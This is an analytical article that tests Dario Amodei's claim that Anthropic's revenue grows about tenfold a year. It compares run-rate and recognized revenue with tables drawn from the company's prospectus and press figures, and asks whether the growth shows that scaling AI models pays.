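# Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic's revenue grows about tenfold a year

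## What Amodei claimed, and what run-rate revenue means

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. Businesses connect their software to Claude through a programming interface, or API, and pay based on how much they use it. Anthropic also sells subscriptions to its applications, including the Claude chatbot. Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei, trained in physics and biology, worked on AI at Baidu and Google, and then led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI. He left OpenAI in December 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic, according to journalist Alex Kantrowitz's profile in Big Technology (2025).

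In several interviews in 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold every year, and treated this as a sign that building larger AI models pays. Three years of such growth would multiply revenue by about a thousand, so the meaning of "revenue" matters here. Recognized revenue is the sales that a company books in a stated period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, scales sales from a recent short period up to a full year. A company that sold $10 million last month has a run rate of about $120 million, even if it sold nothing in the eleven months before.

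### The July 2025 interview

Kantrowitz's interview with Amodei premiered on the *Big Technology Podcast* on July 30, 2025, and The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript. Revenue first came up when Kantrowitz asked why Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than most other heads of AI labs did. Amodei answered that people are bad at judging exponential growth and gave Anthropic's revenue as an example: "Anthropic's revenue every year has grown 10x every year." He said it grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024, and from $1 billion to "well above 4" billion, perhaps $4.5 billion, in the first half of 2025.

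Amodei hedged this heavily. He said Anthropic's planning assumes each time that tenfold growth will not happen again, and he said, "I think it's going to slow down on the business side." He then said that if the exponential went on for two more years, revenue would be "well into the hundred billions". (Two tenfold steps from $4.5 billion give $450 billion.) He said both before and after the figure that this was not a prediction. He used it to show how small an exponential looks two years before it becomes enormous.

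Amodei repeated the figures later in the conversation, when Kantrowitz asked whether Anthropic, which had raised a little under $20 billion, could compete with companies as rich as Meta. He called Anthropic the "fastest growing software company in history at the scale that it's at", which limits the comparison to companies of similar size, though he named none. He also hedged less consistently this time. "Every year I suspect that we'll grow at that scale", he said, but added that he was almost afraid to say so in public because it could not possibly happen again. Suspecting the same growth every year is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about expecting a slowdown.

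When Amodei spoke, the steps included only one completed year of tenfold growth, from $100 million to $1 billion. The earlier step, from zero to $100 million, can't be expressed as a multiple. The 2025 step was unfinished but ahead of pace, because Anthropic had grown about 4.5-fold in seven months, while a steady tenfold annual rate would have produced about 3.8-fold growth.

In the first passage Amodei says "revenue", and in the second he gives dollar figures without naming a measure. The numbers fit run-rate revenue, not recognized revenue. Kantrowitz's profile, which draws on the same interview, gives the July figure as "annualized recurring revenue", up from $1.4 billion in March and $3 billion in May. The 2024 increase also matches run rates. VentureBeat puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion by December.

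Anthropic's accounts settle the matter for 2025. They became public with its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, 2026, before listing its shares, and has since amended. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reports from the amended filing that Anthropic recognized $1.382 billion in revenue from July to September 2025. Anthropic was smaller in the first half of that year, so it had not booked $4.5 billion in those six months.

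### Later versions of the claim

Anthropic and Amodei repeated the growth story over the following months, with subtle changes in wording. In August 2025 Amodei talked to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The episode notes, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics, and 19th-century*, put Anthropic at about $5 billion in "ARR", short for annual (or annualized) recurring revenue. Software companies have traditionally used the term for subscriptions they expect customers to renew, so it is an awkward fit for a business that earns most of its money from metered use.

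A funding announcement of September 2, 2025, which the investor GIC (2025) published, explicitly uses the term "run-rate revenue" and gives figures of about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. It also broadens the July claim by calling Anthropic the "fastest-growing technology company in history", which replaces "software" with "technology" and drops the mention of scale.

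At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025, Amodei said of the revenue, "It's grown 10x a year, every year for the last three years", according to Briefly's *Anthropic C.E.O. Says A.I. Tech Is Solid, But Massive Spending Poses Risk*. The first two steps were the same as in July. He now expected to end 2025 at between $8 billion and $10 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, so the third "10x" was a projection, and growth could turn out to be eightfold. He did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, and even $50 billion would be only five- or sixfold growth. He added that it would be unwise to assume the trend would continue, as Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble as competition with OpenAI* reports, and tied the uncertainty to the difficulty of buying computing capacity years ahead.

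Anthropic made the tenfold claim itself on February 12, 2026, when it announced a $30 billion funding round. Anthropic (2026) gave its run-rate revenue as $14 billion, "growing over 10x annually in each of those past three years". This claim is more exact than Amodei's in July, because it specifies the measure of revenue, and stronger, because "about tenfold" has become "over 10x". The same paragraph dates Anthropic's first dollar of revenue to less than three years earlier, so the first of the three years again starts from zero. Amodei used calendar years, while the years in a count that ends at $14 billion in mid-February presumably run from February to February.

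Press reports worded the claim slightly differently. Axios reported in *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) that the run rate had grown more than 10x annually "over the past three years", which could describe an average. Anthropic had claimed that growth for each year separately, and Fortune (2026) kept the word "each".

Some retellings are wrong. Founderboat's *Dario Amodei CEO Anthropic* (2025), a summary of the July interview, reports that Amodei claimed tenfold growth every year "since its founding". Anthropic was founded in 2021, but in the transcript Amodei starts counting from zero in 2023. Walker (2026), in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026*, puts the $100 million run rate in January 2023 and the $1 billion run rate in January 2025. The $100 million belongs at the end of 2023. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet earned its first dollar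 in January 2023, and Walker's dates would spread one tenfold step over two years, or about threefold growth a year.

Storyboard18 writes that Anthropic's "earnings" grew tenfold. In business reporting that word normally means profit, and Anthropic was unprofitable when Kantrowitz profiled Amodei in July 2025.

A subtler confusion appears in reports of an interview Amodei gave in February 2026. The Decoder (2026) lists Anthropic's yearly "revenue", ending with $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and then gives $14 billion as its "annualized revenue". The $9 billion was also a run rate, measured at the end of 2025, according to an April 2026 Anthropic announcement quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). The $14 billion is the same measure about six weeks later, but a reader would naturally take the yearly figures for sales over whole years.

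### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

The usual method is to multiply the latest month's sales by twelve. Anthropic's is slightly different, because it treats its two kinds of income separately. Ehsan describes the formula from the second amendment to the prospectus, of November 10, 2026:

run-rate revenue = (usage fees of the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, one day short of a year. Anthropic probably chose 28 days because the window always holds four full weeks. Business use of software drops at weekends, and calendar months differ in how many weekends they have.

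An invented company collects $400 million in usage fees over 28 days and $100 million a month in subscriptions. The usage fees come to $5.2 billion a year and the subscriptions to $1.2 billion, so its run rate is $6.4 billion. If usage fees rose by $100 million in the next 28 days and subscriptions stayed level, the run rate would rise by $1.3 billion, to $7.7 billion. A fall of the same size would lower it by $1.3 billion. Customers who pay by use can cut their spending without canceling anything, so most of the run rate rests on the assumption that they will keep spending as they did in the last four weeks.

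According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that run-rate revenue is not a forecast, has not been independently verified, and is not a substitute for recognized revenue, which is reported under the American accounting rules (GAAP). Anthropic also warns that the figure can swing with usage over holidays and can include fees from customers it later finds to have broken its usage policies.

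The two measures differ widely for a company growing this fast, even when both are accurate. Anthropic recognized $16.956 billion in revenue from July to September 2026. Ehsan calculates that four such quarters would total about $67.8 billion, while the run rate on October 31 was about $81 billion. The run rate is higher because it reflects little besides October, while the quarter includes sales from early July, when Anthropic was smaller.

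It is not known whether Anthropic used the same formula in 2025. The earliest public description of the formula seems to date from May 2026, when Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported it, citing an unnamed person (quoted in Willison, 2026). In March 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $1.4 billion, and defined annualized revenue as the past month's revenue times twelve. That may have been Anthropic's method then, or only the reporters' explanation of a number that a source had seen.

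The difference between the two methods hardly matters for a claim of tenfold growth. If the invented company's customers use Claude at a constant daily rate, the older method gives a run rate of about $6.3 billion after a 30-day month, $6.5 billion after a 31-day month and $6 billion after February. The formula in the prospectus gives $6.4 billion. A change in which fees Anthropic counts could matter more, but there is no public evidence either way.

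### Three claims in one phrase

"Tenfold a year" may mean that Anthropic's run rate each December is ten times what it was the December before. Amodei's steps compare year-end run rates in this way, whatever word he used for them. The phrase may also mean that Anthropic's sales in one calendar year were ten times those of the previous year. Most people who hear that a company's revenue "has grown 10x" will understand it this second way, and Amodei's phrasing in July gave them no reason to read it differently.

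Run rate and recognized revenue would grow at the same rate in a company that grew by the same percentage every month for years. Real growth is less steady, so the two rates can differ. If a company's run rate rises from $1 billion to $10 billion over a year at a steady percentage rate, it books about $3.9 billion of sales that year. If the run rate instead stays at $1 billion for eleven months and jumps to $10 billion for December, it books about $1.75 billion. Even accurate year-end run rates therefore cannot by themselves establish how fast recognized revenue grew.

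Finally, the phrase may be a prediction that revenue will grow tenfold again in the next year. Starting from $9 billion in December 2025, that would bring the run rate to about $90 billion in December 2026, and a second such year would bring it to $900 billion in December 2027. Amodei never explicitly predicted this. But in the July answer he moved within a few sentences from past revenue growth to what revenue would be if the exponential continued, and a listener who missed the word "suppose" would have heard a forecast.

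## The claim checked against the reported figures

Anthropic has announced its run rate at irregular intervals, mostly while raising money, and the press has reported figures for some of the months between. The only figure for January 2024, $87 million, comes from the press and appears in VentureBeat and in Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The March 2026 figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*. The $65 billion figure for the summer of 2026 comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, dates it to July. For May 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic's own statement.

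| Date | Run-rate revenue | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | about $87 million | Press (VentureBeat, Futurum) |
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | Company |
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion | Press (The Information) |
| May 2025 | $3 billion | Press (Big Technology) |
| July 2025 | about $4.5 billion | Company (Amodei) |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Company |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Company |
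| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Company |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | Press (Axios) |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | Company |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Company |
| July 2026 | about $65 billion | Press (Axios, Sacra) |
| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | Company (prospectus) |

During 2024 the run rate rose about 11.5-fold if it started at $87 million, and tenfold if it started at the $100 million that Amodei gave. In 2025 it rose about ninefold. The figures for the start and end of 2025 are round numbers, so the true multiple could be anything from about 8 (from $1.05 billion to $8.5 billion) to 10 (from $0.95 billion to $9.5 billion). In the first ten months of 2026 the run rate rose ninefold again.

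Ninefold growth is slightly less than the "over 10x" that Anthropic claimed in February 2026 for each of the past three years. But the run rate rose from $9 billion to $14 billion in the six weeks before that announcement, so the growth figure depends heavily on which months are compared. In February 2025 the run rate was presumably between $1 billion, the January figure, and the $1.4 billion that The Information reported in March. That would make the growth from February 2025 to February 2026 at least tenfold, and nearly twelvefold if the starting figure was $1.2 billion. Anthropic's claim was therefore probably accurate for its most recent year, though Amodei rounded up when he gave "10x" for calendar 2025.

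For the year before that, both February figures are guesses. Growth at a steady rate from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion in December would put the February 2024 figure at about $110 million, which would again make the growth to February 2025 roughly elevenfold.

### Recognized revenue in the prospectus

All of these run rates come from Anthropic or from people who had seen its numbers. The accounts in the prospectus offer a check. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives recognized revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure agrees with the 1,088% increase for 2025 in 金融界's *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus from a month before its public release. (An increase of 1,088% makes revenue 11.88 times as large, because the original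 100% is still there.)

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $197 million for the last quarter of 2024. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report on investor documents that put the second quarter of 2025 at $787 million. Sacra's profile lists the three quarters of 2026, along with $4.585 billion for all of 2025 and $2.545 billion for its first nine months. Subtraction gives the first and last quarters of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was $4.585 billion − $2.545 billion = $2.040 billion. Revenue in the first quarter was $2.545 billion − $1.382 billion (third quarter) − $787 million (second quarter) = $376 million.

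| Period | Recognized revenue | Multiple of the same period a year earlier | Quarter times four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 | – |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 11.9 | – |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $197 million | – | $0.8 billion |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $376 million (by subtraction) | – | $1.5 billion |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $787 million | – | $3.1 billion |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $1.382 billion | – | $5.5 billion |
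| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.040 billion (by subtraction) | 10.4 | $8.2 billion |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.731 billion | 12.6 | $18.9 billion |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.555 billion | 14.7 | $46.2 billion |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.956 billion | 12.3 | $67.8 billion |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interim statements for 2026 are unaudited. Some of the revenue may not last. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. If third-quarter revenue in 2026 were 7% lower, it would still be more than eleven times the revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

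### How a $9 billion run rate fits a year with $4.6 billion of revenue

The $3.9 billion that a company books while its run rate climbs steadily from $1 billion to $10 billion comes from a short calculation. After a fraction *t* of the year the run rate stands at 10^*t* billion dollars, and the year's revenue is the area under that curve:

revenue = ∫₀¹ 10^*t* d*t* = (10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ 3.9 billion dollars

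For any other starting and final run rate, the same calculation gives (end − start) / ln(end / start).

This formula fits 2024 closely. Smooth growth in the run rate from $100 million to $1 billion would produce $391 million of revenue, and starting from $87 million would produce $374 million. Anthropic booked $386 million. The accounts therefore support the claim that the run rate grew about tenfold in 2024, but they don't show which starting figure is right.

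The 2025 figures fit less closely. If the run rate had grown smoothly from $1 billion to $9 billion, revenue for the year would have been about $3.6 billion. Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion, about a quarter more, probably because the run rate was already above the smooth path by the end of July and Anthropic collected sales at the higher level for the rest of the year. The July run rate was about $4.5 billion, compared with $3.6 billion on the smooth path. (The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives $4 billion for July, which is also above the path.)

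The last column of the table allows a closer check, because a quarter's revenue times four is roughly the average run rate during that quarter. The second quarter of 2025 averaged $3.1 billion, close to Big Technology's figure of $3 billion for May. The third quarter averaged $5.5 billion, which is plausible given a run rate of about $4.5 billion in July that passed $5 billion in August. The fourth quarter averaged $8.2 billion as the run rate rose to $9 billion. Only the first quarter is slightly off, with an average of $1.5 billion compared with the $1.4 billion that The Information reported in March. That figure may have been some weeks old when it was published, or growth may have picked up sharply at the end of the month. There is no sign in the accounts that Anthropic inflated its run rate in 2025.

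Some reports put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $10 billion, more than twice what it booked. The number probably comes from forecasts of the run rate. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that Anthropic was on track for an annualized run rate of nearly $10 billion by the end of the year, and Amodei gave a range that topped out at $10 billion at the DealBook Summit that month.

The mistake makes later growth look slower than it was. Comparing the $47 billion run rate of May 2026 with "$10 billion in 2025" gives less than fivefold growth. The run rate in May 2025 was $3 billion, so it grew almost sixteenfold over those twelve months.

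### Gross and net revenue

Many customers buy access to Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes this way, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20 (an invented share). Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and $20 of expense under gross reporting, or $80 of revenue and no expense under net reporting. Profit is the same either way, but revenue is a quarter higher under gross reporting. Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that Anthropic uses gross reporting.

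This complicates comparisons with OpenAI because, as Axios cautions, the two companies may not measure revenue the same way. The size of the effect has drawn some public argument, but the available account is secondhand. According to *Private Company Research Note*, a web page that follows Anthropic's finances up to April 2026, The Information and commentary from OpenAI have suggested that Anthropic's net revenue may be 25% to 30% below its headline run rate. The page does not show how that range was derived.

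The range looks high. If about half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud companies, they would have to keep 50% to 60% of what those customers pay to reach it. The prospectus also suggests a lower figure. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. If that spending includes the cloud companies' fees, as the word "partnerships" suggests, the fees were at most about 19% of revenue, and probably less, because the total also includes marketing.

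A correction of 25% to 30% would still have changed the ranking in April 2026, when Axios put Anthropic's run rate at over $30 billion and OpenAI's at about $25 billion. It would have cut Anthropic's figure to between $21 billion and $22.5 billion, below OpenAI's if OpenAI's was already net. By August the correction no longer affected the ranking, because taking 30% off Anthropic's $65 billion leaves $45.5 billion, more than the $40 billion that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave in an internal message that month.

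The tenfold claim depends much less on whether revenue is counted gross or net of the cloud companies' fees. If the fees take the same share of revenue every year, gross and net revenue grow by the same multiple. If that share rose from 10% to 15% in a year when gross revenue grew tenfold, net revenue would grow 9.4-fold. Even in the extreme case of a rise from zero to 30%, net revenue would grow sevenfold.

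### Which versions of the claim hold

For 2024, "about tenfold" is accurate by both measures. The run rate grew by a factor of 10 to 11.5, and recognized revenue by a factor of 9.4. Anthropic claimed "over 10x" only for its run rate, and the phrase would be wrong for recognized revenue.

For 2025 the multiple depends more on the measure. The run rate grew about ninefold between the two year-ends, which is close enough to count as "about tenfold" but not "over 10x". Recognized revenue for the whole year grew almost twelvefold, and revenue in the last quarter was 10.4 times that of the last quarter of 2024. The run rate, which is the measure that fits Amodei's own figures, therefore gives the lowest multiple for 2025. Full-year revenue, which is probably what most listeners took "revenue" to mean, gives the highest. Anyone who assumed that Amodei meant annual sales got a fair idea of how fast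 Anthropic was growing, but would have been badly wrong about the dollar amounts.

The evidence for 2023 is limited. Anthropic launched Claude in the first quarter and booked $41 million in revenue by the end of the year. That supports Amodei's statement that revenue reached $100 million, if he meant the run rate. A run rate that rose in a straight line from zero at the start of March to $100 million at the end of December would produce about $42 million in revenue, but smooth tenfold growth from $10 million in January would produce a similar $39 million. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from the annual total how the run rate grew, and growth from zero can't be expressed as a multiple.

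By the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year for only two years. The third would have to be 2026, when recognized revenue in the first nine months was 13 times that of the same months in 2025.

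## Whether the growth shows that scaling pays

Amodei never set out in one place how revenue growth is supposed to show that scaling pays. The parts come up at different points in the July 2025 interview, which The Singju Post transcribed. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Training models with more compute and data makes them more capable.
2. Customers pay much more for more capable models.
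3. Each model earns back more than it cost to train, so the company's losses come from spending on the next, larger model.

If all of this is true, revenue should grow fast. But it would also grow fast if Anthropic had a hit product, took customers from a rival or set prices too low to cover its costs. The growth alone is therefore weak evidence that scaling pays, and the premises need separate support.

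Amodei cited coding as evidence that compute makes models better. Scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects, had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in 18 months. He saw no diminishing returns, though he still put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20% to 25%. But in the same interview, he said that every new Claude model also had a better architecture, better data and better training methods. He also described telling investors that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others needed $1 billion to do. If Anthropic really was that much more efficient, part of its revenue growth came from skill, and a rival that spent the same money on chips should expect less growth.

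### Whether customers pay more for better models

Amodei argued for this with a thought experiment in which a company improves its model from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry. He said perhaps 1% of consumers would care, but a drug company such as Pfizer "might pay 10 times more".

Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that models released in the six months to September 30, 2026 earned over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers move to new models quickly, but this doesn't show that they spend more. If Anthropic replaces a model with a better one at the same price and everyone switches, the new model soon earns nearly all the revenue, even if no customer spends more than before.

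A better test is what the same customers spend over time. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as approximately 900% at the end of September 2026. By the usual definition, this means that customers who were already paying a year earlier now pay nine times as much in total, counting those who left as paying nothing. This is probably the best support in the accounts for the premise. But those customers also had a year to roll Claude out to more of their staff, and many would have spent more even if the model had not changed.

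Customers spent more because they used the models more, not because prices rose. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. So customers pay more in total for better models, but not necessarily more per unit of use.

Growth may slow when a lab's models disappoint. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that use dips seasonally in those months. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since an extra $600 million in revenue would have raised third-quarter growth only to 52%.

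If Mowshowitz is right, revenue follows a model's quality relative to its rivals. Sacra likewise describes companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and shift work to whichever is currently better at it. Some of what Anthropic earns from a better model would then otherwise have gone to OpenAI, which has to build a better model to win it back. Scaling could therefore pay much better for the lab that is ahead than for the two labs combined.

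### Anthropic and OpenAI combined

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, adds the two companies' run rates together so that revenue that merely moved between them doesn't count as growth. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's own growth for comparison.

| Period | Combined run rate | Combined growth | Anthropic's growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
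| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 10- to 11.5-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | about 9-fold |
| 2026, to August | $30 billion to $105 billion | 3.5-fold (7.5-fold at a yearly rate) | about 7-fold (to July) |

Combined growth was slower than Anthropic's but still very fast, and it sped up each year. In 2025, Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold as its share of the total doubled from about 15% to 30%. If its share had stayed the same, its run rate would have grown 4.7-fold. Its share then doubled again, to about 62%, by August 2026. OpenAI's run rate also rose, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, so Anthropic gained share mostly by attracting a larger part of the new spending.

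OpenAI reports sales through cloud platforms net and Anthropic reports them gross, but this makes little difference to their combined growth. Taking 30% off Anthropic's figures would lower the combined growth in 2026 from 3.5-fold to 3.1-fold.

Competition between the two labs therefore can't explain most of the growth, but that doesn't show that better models caused it. You and Bye distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (more people adopting existing models). They expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

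Products speed up diffusion. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, is an agent that reads a software project, edits files and runs tests, and a single task can take many calls to the model. A programmer who switches from asking a chatbot questions to handing an agent whole tasks may buy far more from the same model. OpenAI's revenue grew in a similar way earlier. It was about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised it to an annualized $1 billion in 2023.

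But a product also needs a good enough model. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, most of a year after Claude Code came out. That would explain why Anthropic's growth sped up in early 2026, but not the roughly ninefold growth of 2025, most of which came before Opus 4.5.

### Where the money comes from

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic did not name them. The Information had earlier reported that some investors guessed its two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026). Both are coding tools that give many programmers access to models, so if the guess is right, demand was broader than the number of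 customers suggests. But both tools also offer rival models, so they could move a lot of revenue to Anthropic's competitors.

Revenue has since become less concentrated in a few customers. According to Sacra, no customer supplied more than 10% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers worth over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue. The top five still paid about $3.6 billion in the third quarter, more than twice what all customers together had paid a year before.

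*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts. This makes the revenue less secure, but it also makes it better evidence of current demand, because these customers could have cut their spending but mostly raised it.

Anthropic's ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft make it harder to judge from its growth whether scaling pays. Each is an investor, customer, cloud supplier, distributor and competitor of Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by 2036. Google may buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic lists. So some of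 the invested money goes back to the investors as payment for compute.

This loop makes Amazon's growth look stronger, but it does not directly raise Anthropic's revenue. If Amazon invests $5 billion and Anthropic spends it all on Amazon's servers, Amazon's cloud sales rise by $5 billion. Anthropic's sales don't change, because an investment doesn't count as a sale.

The investors could also affect Anthropic's revenue by buying Claude themselves and by bringing in customers. If no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in 2026, no investor can have bought more than that for its own use. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, so some of the growth may be due as much to the cloud companies' sales channels as to better models.

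Finally, Anthropic could use investors' money to sell Claude for less than it costs to run, and so attract customers who would leave if the price rose. The 2025 accounts don't rule this out, because costs were nearly three times revenue. It looks unlikely for the business as a whole in 2026, because Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months, according to Sacra.

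### Whether each model pays for itself

When Kantrowitz asked about losses in July 2025, Amodei answered that annual results are misleading and gave an example using numbers that he said were not Anthropic's.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | – | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
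| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's loss grows about tenfold a year because it is always paying to train a model ten times larger than the one it is selling. Amodei said that if models stopped improving, the company would take a one-time loss on the last one and would probably still have a viable business.

The example leaves out the cost of running the models for customers. Amodei had just called that side of the business "already fairly profitable", so he may have meant revenue after those costs. If he meant revenue before them, and running the first model used up half of its $200 million, the model would only break even.

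In the example, each model also has a full year to earn its money. If models less than six months old bring in over 80% of revenue, a real model may have less time. Kantrowitz raised the related problem that customers could switch to free open models if Anthropic stopped building new ones. Amodei called open source a "red herring" because someone still has to pay to run such models, and said that he only asks whether a competing model is better. But a lab that stops training will eventually face a better model, open or not, so its existing models might be a viable business only for a short time.

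Anthropic has done better in one respect than the example, in which revenue and compute spending both grow tenfold. In 2025 its revenue grew almost twelvefold while its compute spending only tripled, so its revenue per dollar of compute, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", rose steeply. Its operating loss also grew, from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, when operating costs were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. The table combines figures from Almazora, Tully and Sacra, and some of the compute figures were calculated by subtraction or division.

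| Period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | about $2.4 billion | 0.16 |
| Jan–Sep 2025 | $2.55 billion | $4.38 billion | 0.58 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.95 billion | 0.69 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

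In the third quarter of 2026 the ratio fell, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The donations don't affect the ratio, but the rented compute could explain the whole fall in it if that compute cost about 50% more than the same capacity under long contracts. Rijo's quotations from the filing don't include the price difference.

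Revenue per dollar of compute doesn't show whether models pay for themselves, because the compute total covers both running current models and developing future ones. In Amodei's example the ratio in 2025 is 0.2, although every model earns twice what it cost. The ratio can also be above 1 when a model loses money. Suppose a company spent $10 billion training a model last year. This year the model brings in $6 billion, costs $2 billion to run and then becomes obsolete, while the company spends $2 billion on a successor. The ratio is 1.5, but the model has recovered only $4 billion of its $10 billion training cost.

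Even with a full breakdown of compute, dividing costs and revenue among models would require some arbitrary choices. Models share the costs of research, data and failed experiments, and one subscription can give access to several models.

It is easier to ask whether the models have paid for themselves as a group. From the start of 2024 to September 2026, Anthropic took in about $38 billion and spent about $29 billion on compute, including compute for models it had not yet released. After salaries, sales and all other costs, its operating losses add up to $12.3 billion. If more than $12.3 billion of its spending went on unreleased models, the released ones have together covered their costs since 2024. That is plausible, since Anthropic's compute bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

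The net losses in the headlines are much larger, but they are a poor measure of whether scaling pays. They came to about $42 billion in 2025 and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $34 billion of the first figure and $94 billion of the second came from accounting charges, mostly on financing that investors can convert into shares. The charges on that financing grow when the company's shares rise in value. Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion on a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and those shares then triple in value to $3 billion. Anthropic books a $2 billion loss without paying anyone.

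### Revenue as a measure of capability

Usage-based fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and companies don't usually keep paying by the task for useless work. You and Bye conclude from the growth that AI has become substantially more useful within months, which seems right.

The size of the revenue growth is a poor guide to how much more capable the models have become. Revenue can grow because more companies adopt the same models, and it can fall even as models improve if competition lowers prices faster than use grows. A small improvement can also raise revenue sharply if it lets an agent finish a job it previously needed help with. Tests such as SWE-bench measure capability more directly, at least for the tasks they cover.

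Revenue also reflects only the abilities that customers are buying. Sacra finds that Anthropic has no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research. Claude could therefore have become much better at biochemistry with hardly any effect on sales so far, and how much Pfizer would pay for that improvement is still hypothetical.

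## Whether tenfold growth can continue

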